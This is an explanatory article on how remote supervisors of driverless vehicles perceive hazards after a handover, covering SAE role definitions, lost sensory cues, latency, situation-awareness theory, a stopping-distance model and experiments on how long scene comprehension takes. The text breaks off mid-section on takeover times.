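# How remote human supervisors of automated vehicles perceive hazards and act after handover

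## What remote operators do and what they cannot sense

Some automated vehicles now carry passengers and goods on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Hardware and software, together called the automated driving system, steer, brake and monitor the surroundings. When the system meets a situation it cannot resolve, it requests help from people in distant offices, who see the road through the vehicle's cameras.

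In an ordinary case, a driverless taxi comes to road works that are not on its map, where a row of cones could be closing either of two lanes. The car stops and sends a request over the mobile network. A person in an office, who may have been busy with a different car a minute earlier, looks at the cones on a screen and tells the car which lane is open or draws a path around the works. The car then drives on. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a standard whose terms much of the industry uses, gives an unannounced construction zone as an example of remote help. *Fleet response* (2024), the American robotaxi company Waymo's account of its own service, includes the question of which lane the cones close.

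A remote operator is anyone outside the vehicle who monitors, advises or drives it. Handover is the moment when a person or an automated system asks the operator to advise or control a vehicle they were not driving. The natural comparison is with an active driver, someone in the vehicle who has been driving continuously and has watched the hazard approach.

### Three roles, and who is driving in each

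The SAE definitions depend on who performs the "dynamic driving task". *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021), the international edition of the same standard, defines this task as steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other people. It excludes choosing the destination.

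In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle information or advice when the automated driving system meets something it cannot manage, but the system still performs the whole driving task. This is true even when the person supplies a new path, or sees through the cameras that an object in the lane is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to drive over it. In remote driving, the person performs some or all of the driving task in real time and has the authority to overrule the system. That person is the driver, and SAE International does not count remote driving as automation.

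The vehicle's level on SAE's scale from 0 to 5 also depends on this difference. A Level 3 system drives but needs a human ready to take over, while a Level 4 system can bring itself to a safe stop without one. In a 2021 interview in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, the chair of the SAE committee gave the example of a passing manoeuvre. The vehicle is Level 3 if it needs a remote person to drive it through the manoeuvre, and Level 4 if a remote person sends instructions and the vehicle does the passing itself.

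J3016 defines "monitor" in general but does not define remote monitoring. The gap matters because a person who watches a vehicle without giving it instructions is in a different position from one who answers its questions. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) treats monitoring as a third role with very limited powers, such as triggering an emergency stop. *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems*, from the British standards body BSI, also lists monitoring, assistance and driving as separate functions. In monitoring, the automated system drives. Yet BSI's vocabulary (2023) counts watching a vehicle with a view to immediate safety-critical intervention as remote driving, so a person watching with a hand near a stop button is a monitor in the survey's terms but a driver in that vocabulary.

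The line between advising and driving is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, point out that recognising and classifying objects is part of the driving task, which in remote assistance the automated system should perform alone. An assistant who declares an object to be an empty bag has therefore done part of that task. Phil Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, goes further in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, arguing that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", although they are not full teleoperators. Waymo rejects the description. For the study of hazard perception, the label matters less than the assistant's judgement, because if the bag has a brick in it, the consequences are the same whoever was formally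 driving.

Sources use different names for these roles. Many engineers call all of them teleoperation, a word that SAE International avoids because writers use it inconsistently. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, use "remote management" for much of what SAE's J3016 calls remote assistance. European Union law defines a "remote intervention operator", who must not drive the vehicle, as DGITM's *Remote intervention* (2024) explains for the French transport ministry. A proposed clarification to the United Nations (UNECE) *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" as the same thing, support given while the system keeps the whole driving task. Under J3016, a remote driver can sit in the back seat or stand beside the car with a key fob. By contrast,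 *Research Needs in Teleoperation* (2025), from the German federal road research institute BASt, limits "teleoperation" to people who cannot see the vehicle directly, and only they face the perceptual problem discussed here.

### From request to command

A handover begins when the vehicle detects a problem or a person notices one. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated-vehicle safety, calls conditions the system cannot handle "triggers." The system then brings the vehicle into a minimal risk condition, which J3016 defines as a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may stop on the road shoulder or in its lane.

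According to Bogdoll and colleagues, automated systems can often detect such cases themselves. But a system that misreads a scene without detecting any uncertainty does not request help, so only a person who is already watching could step in. Many services have no one watching. Waymo explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its assistants do not watch vehicles continuously and respond only to requests from the car. It had about 70 assistants on duty at a time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

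The vehicle then sends a request, which may contain a precise question or only indicate that something is wrong. Mutzenich and colleagues expect an operator to respond sooner to a stated cause, such as a failed sensor, than to an unexplained perception error, because with the latter the operator must first find out why the vehicle called. The control centre then has to connect an operator, who may still be on another call. Meanwhile, the scene keeps changing. Waymo notes that its cars continue to evaluate the road while they wait, and that a lane may clear before any answer arrives.

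Once connected, a Waymo operator sees live feeds from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional graphic of what the car detects around it, and can use a rewind function. The graphic shows the software's interpretation, so it leaves out any object the software has missed. The camera feeds give the operator an independent check.

The operator has to use these feeds to build situation awareness, which means perceiving what is in the scene, understanding what it means and predicting what comes next. At the road works, the operator has to see a worker with a sign, understand that the sign holds back oncoming traffic, and expect the worker to turn it. The operator also has to find hazards, meaning anything that could lead to a crash or an injury if nobody responds. Some of these are latent hazards, visible signs that a danger may develop, such as a parked van that could hide a child. They are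 easy to miss on a screen because nothing is happening yet.

Then the operator decides what to do and sends a command. Majstorović and colleagues sort the commands in the research literature into six kinds, which differ in how much of the driving task the vehicle still performs itself.

| Command | What the operator supplies | What the vehicle still does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control (remote driving) | Steering, throttle and brake in real time | Carries out the signals |
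| Shared control (remote driving) | The same | Overrides a command that would cause a collision or take it off the road |
| Trajectory guidance (remote driving) | A path with speeds | Follows the path and keeps the vehicle stable |
| Waypoint guidance (remote assistance) | Points clicked on an image or a map | Plans its own motion near those points and may deviate from them |
| Interactive path planning (remote assistance) | A choice among paths that the vehicle has computed | Refines the chosen path and drives it |
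| Perception modification (remote assistance) | An outline around a doubtful object, marked as free space or obstacle | All planning and driving |

Further down the table, the operator does less manual control and latency matters less, but the need for judgement does not fall as much. An operator who marks an object as free space makes only one decision, but it changes the model of the surroundings that the vehicle uses for planning.

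Last, the vehicle carries out the command or, under remote assistance, may refuse it. Waymo says that its system can use or reject the advice, and the car may stop anyway if stopping is safest. BASt distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by who makes the final decision to leave the minimal risk condition and set off again. The automated system decides under remote assistance, and the remote driver decides under remote driving. The ability to refuse offers some protection, but it has failed at least once. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the industry's remote staff by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal finding that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information.

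### What reaches the office

A remote operator and an active driver looking at the same street can receive quite different information from it. Mutzenich and colleagues give the fullest comparison, in a review that argues from how the senses work and from experience with ships, aircraft and robots. The review identifies what the operator loses but does not measure how much each loss matters on the road.

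Field of view is where the remote operator may have an advantage over a driver in the vehicle. A driver's eyes and three mirrors leave some blind spots, while cameras all round a vehicle can show every side at once. However, a driver can lean forward to see past a van, while the operator can see only from where the cameras are mounted. Operators can also mistake which way a camera is pointing. Mutzenich and colleagues describe a robot rescue competition in which an operator turned the robot's camera to inspect something and forgot to turn it back. He drove the robot into the crowd because he believed the camera faced forward when it pointed 90 degrees to the left.

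A remote operator has fewer cues to depth than a driver in the vehicle. As a driver moves, near things slide across the view faster than far ones, and the brain uses the difference to judge distance. This is called motion parallax, and a forward camera view provides less of it. An ordinary flat screen also shows both eyes the same picture. Lower image quality removes further cues, and the camera and mobile network limit how detailed the picture can be. Mutzenich and colleagues estimate that four high-definition cameras need 50 megabits per second or more, and tunnels, trees and rural gaps in coverage can all interrupt the connection. A coarse picture loses small or distant hazards first, such as a child's head above a car bonnet.

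Remote operators hear sound from the vehicle at reduced quality, if at all, and over the noise of the office. A driver in the vehicle may hear a siren before seeing the ambulance. An ordinary workstation also conveys no motion. A driver in the vehicle can feel braking, a slippery surface or a bump, and this feeling helps in judging speed, which is hard to do from pictures alone. Steering feel, the pull of the wheel, is also missing unless the workstation imitates it. The loss of motion and steering feel matters most for a remote driver, who has to control the vehicle without them, and less for an assistant who chooses a path with a mouse.

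The most important difference between an active driver and a remote operator may be memory of the last minute, which no camera supplies directly. A driver who saw a cyclist go behind a lorry knows that somebody is still there, but an operator who connects after that has not seen the cyclist. Most accounts of situation awareness treat it as something a person builds up over a journey, and Mutzenich and colleagues object that a remote operator has not been on the journey. They contrast the operator, who took in nothing of the surroundings before connecting, with a person behind the wheel of a car that has been driving itself. Even if that person was playing on a tablet, they probably took in something.

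Remote operators are in no personal danger. Some have said that the work feels like a game, and Mutzenich and colleagues worry that this detachment lowers their sense of risk. The worry is plausible, but it rests on operators' remarks and a regulator's concern. Being calm might equally help a remote operator judge better than a frightened driver would.

Information from all of these channels reaches the operator late. Latency is the delay between an event at the vehicle and its appearance on the operator's screen, or between a command and its effect, and the two can differ widely. Motional, another developer, told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that information takes 300 milliseconds to travel from vehicle to operator and 80 milliseconds in the other direction. At 50 kilometres per hour, a 300-millisecond delay means a remote driver would see the road from about four metres behind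 the car's current position.

Remote operators can also use information that no driver has. The vehicle's radar and laser sensors pick up objects that eyes miss. Maps can show what lies behind the next building, and other vehicles in the fleet may already have reported a closed road. Replay can show part of the minute the operator missed, possibly including a cyclist. But each extra display takes time to read and adds to the operator's workload. Whether the operator has that time depends on what the vehicle is doing.

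### Moving vehicles and stopped vehicles

An operator has time to review the scene when the vehicle is stationary. In the road-works case, the taxi has already stopped, so the operator can rewind the video, check the side cameras and look again at the cones before answering. Another ten seconds' delay makes the passengers impatient and perhaps holds up traffic, but it does not move the car closer to the cones. Stopping also has risks, because a minimal risk condition may leave the vehicle in a live lane, where other drivers have to avoid it.

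Much of the danger with a stopped vehicle comes when it restarts. Mutzenich and colleagues mention a shuttle in Bryan, Texas, that stops for a pedestrian or an object in the road and waits for a remote operator to authorise it to continue. The operator can look for as long as they like, but a safe restart depends on their noticing if a second pedestrian is about to follow the first. Companies may also allow only particular staff to restart a vehicle. At Waymo, only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

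When a moving vehicle hands over to a remote operator, the operator has a deadline, and how strict it is depends on their role. A Waymo car can send a question about traffic cones while it is still approaching them. Its automated system keeps driving, so the car can slow down or stop if the answer comes late. The deadline is stricter for remote driving. BASt describes a Level 3 system that detects that it will soon leave the conditions it was designed for and requests a remote driver with at least ten seconds' notice. At 100 kilometres per hour, the vehicle covers about 280 metres in ten seconds. In that time the operator has to take in the feeds, find the hazards and get ready to steer, because the vehicle then depends on the operator.

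The meaning of takeover time, the time from the request to the person's first control action, therefore depends on whether the vehicle is moving. Five seconds may be dangerously slow at speed, but if the vehicle is stopped, it may be a sign that the operator hardly looked before acting.

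## How a remote operator comes to understand a scene, in theory

An operator spends only part of the takeover time moving a hand or a foot, and the rest working out what is happening. Researchers describe this working out in two main ways. Mica Endsley, who studies how people work with machines, treats awareness as knowledge that a person builds at three levels. In a rival account, the psychologist Ulric Neisser describes a cycle in which people's expectations direct what they look at, and what they see changes their expectations. Endsley worked with military pilots and Neisser wrote about perception in general, so both accounts need some adapting for a remote operator who joins a scene halfway through.

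### Three levels of awareness

In a chapter of *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (1994), edited by Gilson, Garland and Koonce, Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perception of "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", comprehension and projection. At the first level, a driver knows where other vehicles and obstacles are and how they are moving. At the second, the driver combines those facts and relates them to the driver's goals. Projection lets the driver foresee a collision early enough to avoid it. Each level depends on the one before, and a novice may see everything an expert sees but be unable to combine it.

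Mutzenich and colleagues give an example in which perception is easy and comprehension is hard. A driver may edge slowly through a crowd that is blocking the road, but not if the crowd has gathered round an injured person. Suppose a driverless taxi stops at such a crowd and requests help. The operator sees a dozen people standing in the road with their backs to the camera. To comprehend the scene, the operator has to work out that someone is lying on the ground in the middle, whereas an active driver might have seen the person fall. Projection then means expecting the people to stay and an ambulance to arrive, perhaps from behind the taxi.

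Attention and working memory limit how fast anyone can understand a scene. Working memory is the small store in which people hold and combine the information they are using. To predict what will happen, a person has to hold in working memory the present state of the scene, its likely future state and the rules that connect the two. Experienced people get round the limit by recognising a scene as one of a familiar kind, using patterns in long-term memory that psychologists call schemata. Endsley cites Gary Klein's studies of fire commanders, who rarely compared possible actions. They concentrated on classifying the situation, and once they had classified it, a response came to mind.

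A wrong classification also prompts a response. Endsley's example is the USS Vincennes, the American warship whose crew shot down a commercial airliner. Confusing identification signals and poor information about the aircraft's changes in altitude led the crew to believe it was hostile. Endsley attributes the error to that belief, not to the decision that followed from it. The case closely resembles remote operation because the crew was judging a distant object mainly through instruments.

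Endsley also stresses that awareness is often "built up over time". For example, nobody can tell from one still image whether a van is slowing down. On her account, an operator who joins mid-scene knows a lot about roads in general but almost nothing about this one, and has to build an understanding of it from what they perceive.

### Perception and expectation in a cycle

Kip Smith and P. A. Hancock, in another chapter of the volume by Gilson and colleagues, build on Neisser's cycle. The surroundings inform a person and change what they know. That knowledge directs their actions, such as turning their head or creeping forward at a junction, and those actions bring in new information. Banks, Plant and Stanton explain in *Driver error or designer error* that something in the scene triggers a schema (bottom-up processing), and the schema then directs attention and action (top-down processing).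 Both processes can happen at once. Following the psychologist Donald Norman, they list three ways this goes wrong: people activate the wrong schema, fail to activate the right one, or trigger an active one wrongly.

This account predicts a different difficulty for the operator looking at the crowd, who starts with an expectation set by the request itself. If the request reads "path blocked by pedestrians", the operator may think of people crossing or leaving a concert, and look for what matters in that case, which is a gap. They search the edges of the crowd and never study the middle. Extra time does not automatically correct this mistake, because the expectation also determines where the operator looks during that time.

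Smith and Hancock object to treating awareness as a snapshot. Air traffic controllers talk of "losing the picture", and experienced ones often notice that they are losing it. Smith and Hancock conclude that the same ability both builds the picture and judges whether it is good enough for the task. Remote operators who have only just connected have not yet built a picture, so, unlike those controllers, they may not notice that something is missing.

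The two accounts overlap more than the dispute between their supporters suggests. In Endsley's theory, too, long-term memory guides attention, so expectation has a place in both. Endsley, in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), replies that her critics have misread the model, and Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, agrees with her about these misreadings. The two sides still disagree over whether awareness is a state of knowledge or an activity. A good written or video summary could give operators much of their awareness if it is a state, but if it is an activity, they also need to explore the scene by choosing cameras and replaying the moments that puzzle them.

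Evidence for the cycle comes partly from what people say about their own thinking. Plant and Stanton (2015), in *The process of processing*, tested the cycle against pilots' accounts of critical decisions. They also found a counter-cycle, which they attribute to the skilled behaviour of experts, so the simple cycle does not cover everything. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, showed ten drivers eight short road videos and asked after each one what was happening and what would happen next. Many answers mixed the two. One participant, asked only about the present, described a bend and then slowing down for it. The researchers take this as a sign that people combine comprehension and prediction. That is evidence against a strict sequence of steps, but hardly against Endsley's weaker claim that good prediction depends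 on comprehension.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who have not been controlling a system tend to be slow to take it over when the automation fails. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and they noticed it in aircraft and control rooms long before anyone drove cars remotely. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied a navigation task automated with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions. When the program failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide. The amount of control they had kept before the failure made a large difference.

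The two researchers mainly blame a shift from active to passive processing. A person watching a program choose each turn doesn't have to use the route information, as they would if they were choosing. Lost practice, different feedback from an automated system, too much trust in it, and declining attention over a long, quiet watch may also contribute. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) links the problem to people's tendency to think about things unrelated to the task.

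Drivers in automated cars show the same pattern. According to research reviewed in *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (2025), drivers who may take their hands off the wheel spread their gaze more widely, look less at the centre of the road and glance less often at places that matter for safety. The problem remains even when drivers choose when to take back control. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers’ lane changing* (2018), drivers took over when they wanted to overtake. With partial automation they took about a second longer to begin the lane change, yet their speed and position still varied more than in manual driving.

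*The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) proposes definitions for a term that researchers had used without agreeing on its meaning. The definitions depend on whether a person physically controls the vehicle and how far they are monitoring the situation. An active driver does both and is in the loop. A person who watches the road while the system drives is on the loop, and a person who does neither is out of the loop. The definitions do not depend on where the person sits, so by extension, a remote monitor who is following the video is on the loop, and an assistant waiting for the next request is out of it.

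### Physical absence and inattention

Mutzenich and colleagues argue in their review that accounts of situation awareness built for people in the vehicle do not fit remote operators. They keep Endsley's three levels but object to her description of awareness as an "ongoing" process that draws on feedback from the "immediate" environment. An operator who joins mid-journey has no ongoing awareness, and the operator's immediate environment is an office. They add that operators will normally join mid-journey, because constant watching would take one operator per car, which no service could afford.

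This argument combines being absent with not having paid attention, which usually occur together in remote operation but can occur separately. In a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, the driver was present but inattentive. A Tesla running on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching, hit a lorry's trailer that was crossing the highway. Banks and colleagues report that Autopilot had been on for about 37 minutes and that the car had detected hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. It had shown seven visual warnings, six of which escalated to a tone. The driver took no evasive action. Being physically present for the whole journey had not given the driver the awareness that the situation needed.

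Banks and colleagues use Neisser's cycle to explain the driver's behaviour. In their account, after about nine months with a seemingly dependable system, the driver expected it to cope and so had little reason to look up. This is a reconstruction, since nobody could ask the driver, but the vehicle's records alone show that the "ongoing" awareness Endsley describes can lapse inside a car as well.

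A remote monitor who has watched one vehicle for ten minutes has ongoing awareness of its surroundings despite being far away. "Dropping in" therefore results from how a company organises the work, which it could change by paying people to watch continuously.

Distance does cause other difficulties. An inattentive driver who looks up immediately regains the full view, sounds and feel of the road, while even a fully attentive remote operator has a delayed picture and feels no motion. Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, point out that operators need to be aware of their own controls and displays as well as the street. They must also know how good the connection is and whether there are blind spots between the cameras.

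It is unclear how much worse off a remote operator is than an inattentive driver. Mutzenich and colleagues cite an experiment by Mok and colleagues in which drivers who had been using a tablet needed 5 to 8 seconds to take back control. Mutzenich and colleagues assume that a remote operator would need longer, which is reasonable, but their review includes no test of both groups on the same scene. Endsley's theory can apply to an operator who starts with almost no awareness of the scene, but it gives little guidance on how the operator would build that awareness.

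### How researchers measure awareness

Researchers cannot observe awareness directly, so every experiment on remote operators uses a substitute measure. The best-known method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The experimenter stops a simulation at a random moment, blanks the screen and asks the participant, for example, where the nearest car was and what it was about to do. The experimenter can then check the answers against the simulation's record, which makes the score objective.

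Stopping the task is also the method's obvious weakness. Two studies in Endsley's *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) found that the interruptions did not disturb normal performance, but Linkov and Vanžura report that critics still consider them intrusive. The method also can't be used on public roads, where nobody can freeze traffic. In a related method, the operator answers questions while the task continues, which avoids the pause but takes some of the operator's attention. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) is part of research seeking bodily signals that could replace the questions.

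Fixed questions also miss anything the experimenter did not think to ask about. Mutzenich and colleagues give the example of a person who is aware of the weather throughout but gets no credit for it because no question mentions it. Blanking the screen before asking questions also tests memory. Linkov and Vanžura cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which experienced drivers answered better than inexperienced ones after the screen went black, but not when the last image stayed visible. A blank screen may be the wrong test for the operator of a stopped car, who can keep looking at the picture.

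Free verbal report lets people say what they noticed in their own words. In their video study, Mutzenich and colleagues sorted the answers into themes, and about 30 per cent of what people mentioned about the present scene concerned the road itself. In a trial run people did not know what to say, so the researchers played them a sample answer, which may have shaped the replies. People also reported things that were not there. One described a car flashing its lights, and another spoke of indicating before passing a vehicle, which the video could not have shown. The researchers attributed the second error to a schema, since drivers are supposed to indicate. They left such errors out of the count, so a longer list of items does not mean a more accurate picture. Omissions are also hard to interpret, because people may not mention a parked van that they have seen.

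An eye tracker records where operators look and for how long, without interrupting them, and it works on real roads. Linkov and Vanžura cite a study in which eye fixations predicted scores on the freeze test. But looking is necessary for understanding, not sufficient. The operator in the earlier example might look at the crowd for ten seconds and still take it for a queue.

Performance measures record results, which for a remote driver might be the number of cones hit or of sudden jerks in braking. In work on rescue robots, Yanco and Drury counted collisions and the time operators spent adjusting the camera. Such results can be a misleading guide to awareness, which Wickens distinguishes from the choice of an action. An operator may understand a scene fully but steer badly because of latency, or misunderstand it and avoid an accident by luck. Researchers can also ask operators to rate their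 own awareness, but Endsley found that these ratings do not correlate with the objective tests, and she regards them as a measure of confidence. Operators with high confidence and low awareness would therefore rate themselves well, although this combination is perhaps the most dangerous.

### A timing model for a moving vehicle

A simple calculation shows what it costs a remote driver to join late. Suppose a hazard appears ahead of a car travelling at speed v. The car keeps that speed while the picture travels to the operator (t_down), while the operator works out the scene (t_understand) and reacts (t_react), and while the command travels back (t_up). It then brakes at a constant rate a. Before it stops, it covers a distance of

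D = v(t_down + t_understand + t_react + t_up) + v²/2a

The inputs are illustrative. The car travels at 13.4 metres per second (30 mph) and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so braking alone takes about 18 metres. Reaction takes 1.5 seconds. Latency is 0.15 seconds each way, though the delays reported by commercial services vary. The time to understand the scene is either zero or 7 seconds. In an experiment by Lu and colleagues, 7 seconds was the low end of the time people needed to reconstruct a traffic layout from video.

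| Person in control | Latency, both ways | Time to understand | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver in the car | none | 0 s | 38 m |
| Remote driver already following the scene | 0.3 s | 0 s | 42 m |
| Inattentive driver in the car | none | 7 s | 132 m |
| Remote driver who has just connected | 0.3 s | 7 s | 136 m |

Latency adds 4 metres whether or not the person was already following the scene, and having to understand the scene first adds another 94. On these figures, halving the latency would save 2 metres, while shortening the time needed to understand the scene by one second would save more than 13. If the hazard is 60 metres ahead, the newly connected remote driver has about 1.3 seconds to understand the scene.

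The model probably exaggerates the gap because it assumes that the operator finishes understanding the scene before starting to react. In Neisser's cycle, people act on a first impression and correct it as they go, so a remote driver could brake at once and work out the scene while slowing down. That would shorten the distance but risk a collision from behind if the operator has not yet looked there. The third row also gives the driver in the car the same 7 seconds, which is more than Mutzenich and colleagues would expect. The model does not describe remote assistance, in which the automated driving system still does the braking.

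### When the vehicle has stopped

When a car is stationary, its stopping distance is zero however long the operator takes. In field trials cited by Mutzenich and colleagues, operators of semi-autonomous robots needed about 29 seconds to understand a problem when the robot reported that its plan had failed, and 162 seconds when it could give no cause. A parked car can usually wait that long in either case, but a car moving at 30 mph would travel nearly 400 metres in 29 seconds.

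The risk then comes from what the operator believes when the car sets off. An operator who mistakes the people around the casualty for an ordinary crowd may tell the taxi to creep past, even after a minute of calm study. Reacting quickly afterwards gives limited protection. With the latency, reaction time and braking used above, a car that pulls away at 1.5 metres per second squared travels about 3 metres before a remote driver's correction stops it. This assumes the operator notices the error as soon as the car moves, but someone who expects a clear path may not be looking for a mistake.

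The longer an operator studies a recording, the more the live scene can change. If they spend 20 seconds on a replay, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 28 metres in that time. The operator can understand the recorded scene correctly and still give the wrong command, unless they check the live feed again just before sending it.

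## Experiments on the time people need to understand a traffic scene

The 7 seconds in the timing model come from an experiment about drivers inside automated cars. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) studied how long people need to take in the surrounding traffic after a period of inattention. They showed animated motorway clips on a computer monitor to 34 people at an engineering university. The conditions happen to resemble those of a remote operator who has just connected, because participants saw a flat picture, felt no motion, heard motorway noise unrelated to the cars on the screen, and knew nothing about the traffic before the clip began.

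### Where the 7 seconds come from

Each clip showed a three-lane road from the driver's seat, with mirrors and either four or six other cars, and lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. The screen then went black, and participants rebuilt the final moment on a plan of the road, placing each car and marking it as slower than, faster than or as fast as their own. Two groups saw the same final moments, but their clips started at different times, which separates the effect of viewing time from the difficulty of the traffic. The group that saw the longer clip counted the cars more accurately in 21 of the 24 scenes, placed them more accurately in 20 and judged their speeds more accurately in 23.

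The benefit of extra time ran out at different points for different kinds of knowledge.

| What the viewer had to get right | Viewing time after which accuracy no longer improved significantly |
|---|---|
| Which lane each car was in | 3 s |
| How many cars there were | 7 s |
| The overall shape of the layout | 7 s |
| Where each car was | 12 s |
| Whether each car was faster or slower | Still improving at 20 s |

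After about 7 seconds, a viewer knows roughly how many cars there are and how they are arranged, which is mostly only the first of Endsley's three levels. The ten seconds' notice in BASt's example would be enough for a remote driver to count the cars, but perhaps not to judge their positions accurately.

The evidence for the 7-second mark is also weaker than it looks. Lu and colleagues compared 15 pairs of clip lengths, so they set a strict threshold for statistical significance. Counting improved moderately between 7 and 20 seconds (an effect size of 0.54), but the improvement did not pass that threshold. The score for the overall layout supports the 7-second mark more firmly, since it hardly changed after 7 seconds.

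Eye tracking suggests why people take longest to judge speed. Between 2 and 4 seconds into a clip, participants looked about equally at the road ahead and the mirrors. From about 7 seconds, they looked mostly at the road. Lu and colleagues infer that people first locate the cars and then follow individual cars, which they have to do to judge speed. Judging speed was also hard because no car's speed differed from that of the participant's own car by more than 9 kilometres per hour. People might notice larger differences sooner.

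Participants were poor judges of their own performance. Those who found the task difficult or felt they had too little time did not score noticeably worse than the others. This matters because the operator of a stopped vehicle decides when they have looked long enough. In a small pilot study, seven people pressed a key when they would have felt safe taking over. They were generally ready within 12 seconds, and nobody was ready before 3 seconds. But feeling ready may be a poor indication of how much a person has understood.

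### Choosing a manoeuvre

Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over!*, asked 32 participants to choose an action before they rebuilt the scene, because an accurate picture of the traffic is useful only if it leads to a good decision. In 16 of the 28 clips, a car ahead in the participant's lane braked to a standstill and was about 20 metres away by the end of the clip. At 100 kilometres per hour, braking could not prevent the collision. The right answer was to steer into a free lane or, if cars blocked both sides, to brake and reduce the impact. The other 12 clips required no action.

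After watching clips of 3 to 9 seconds, participants chose correctly about 95 per cent of the time in ordinary traffic, but only 75 to 80 per cent when a stationary car was ahead. Longer clips did not significantly improve their choices in these hazard scenes. The researchers suggest that the cars blocking an escape route became apparent only at the end, so seeing more of the build-up helped little.

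Most of the mistakes were cautious. When the left lane was the only way out, participants correctly chose it 99 times and chose to brake 23 times, and nobody steered into the car on the right.

What participants remembered was only weakly linked to what they chose. When a car blocked the left lane and participants correctly steered right, 31 per cent of them left that car off the plan afterwards. Participants who chose wrongly remembered it at least as often. Lu and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure may act on instinct or habit, or may see a car without being sure where to place it. A rebuilt scene is therefore an imperfect guide to what an operator would have done.

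Across participants, accuracy in counting and placing cars had almost no correlation with good decisions, but errors in judging speed correlated at −0.43 with correct choices. This is one correlation among 32 people, but it raises the possibility that good choices depend on knowledge other than the kind that levels off at about 7 seconds.

The timings also changed in the second experiment, where some cars differed in speed from the participant's by 20 kilometres per hour. In ordinary traffic, neither counting nor speed judgement improved significantly between 3 and 9 seconds. Both improved significantly in the hazard clips, where neighbouring cars were speeding up or slowing down. This fits Lu and colleagues' 2017 conclusion that no single warning time suits every traffic situation. A remote operator may understand a quiet street in 3 seconds but need far longer at a busy junction.

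A visible hazard can also narrow attention when people first see a scene. At the end of the 1-second clips, 48 per cent of participants were looking at the rear-view mirror in ordinary traffic, but only 10 per cent were doing so when a stationary car was ahead. The researchers compare this to crime witnesses focusing on a weapon. A remote operator who connects and sees a lorry filling the front camera view may likewise be slow to check the other cameras.

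### Latent hazards after an interruption

In *An empirical exploration of the impact of transition of control*, Vlakveld, Vissers and colleagues (2015) studied latent hazards at SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, whereas the stationary car in the second Delft experiment was in plain view. Ninety experienced drivers watched 13 animated clips of about 34 seconds, each with one latent hazard chosen by a panel of driving examiners. In one clip, a van stood just before a pedestrian crossing and could have hidden somebody about to cross. In another, passengers who had left a bus might have walked round the front of it. None of the hazards developed into actual danger.

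In about half of the clips, a list of words replaced the road for 5 seconds, and the participants read the words aloud. The clip then resumed 5 seconds further on, as if the traffic had kept moving. The road reappeared 2 seconds before the hazard could first have developed for 48 participants, 4 seconds before for 22, and 6 seconds before for the remaining 20. An eye tracker recorded whether the participants looked at the hazard, and they pressed a key whenever they felt that a hazard might develop.

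| Time from the road's return to the hazard | Looked at it, without and with interruption | Pressed the key, without and with interruption |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 60% and 47% | 35% and 24% |
| 4 s | 62% and 59% | 34% and 34% |
| 6 s | 69% and 52% | 35% and 25% |

The experiment is weak evidence that drivers recover within 4 seconds. Only the drops in the 2-second group were statistically significant, but the share of hazards that drivers looked at fell by more in the 6-second group, which had the most time to recover. With only 20 people, the experiment was too small to distinguish that larger drop from chance.

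Vlakveld and colleagues speculate that drivers first carry on scanning by routine, then realise that something has changed and begin a conscious search, which is more prone to error. They also mention that the group was small and had a different mix of men and women. It seems safer to conclude only that the interruption did harm at 2 seconds, since the experiment does not show when the harm ended.

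Even without an interruption, these experienced drivers looked at only 60 to 69 per cent of the hazards and pressed the key for about a third. Comparisons between remote operators and attentive drivers should use that level as the baseline, not perfect detection. The interruption was also milder than a handover, because participants had watched the street before the words appeared and returned to the same street 5 seconds later. An operator who connects to an unfamiliar vehicle has not seen the street beforehand.

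The institute later studied the question in a driving simulator. Fifty people played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself, and they received a takeover request as they approached each of eight latent hazards. Those with 4 seconds' notice looked at 29 per cent of the hazards, and those with 6 seconds' notice looked at 47 per cent.

Lu and colleagues describe an experiment by Samuel and colleagues in which drivers needed at least 8 seconds' notice to detect a latent pedestrian hazard as accurately as they did when actively driving.

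### Why a hand on the wheel is not understanding

Drivers in the car often take over in much less time than this. A 2025 review found that mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. Lu and colleagues report that several simulator studies found means of about 1 second in urgent situations.

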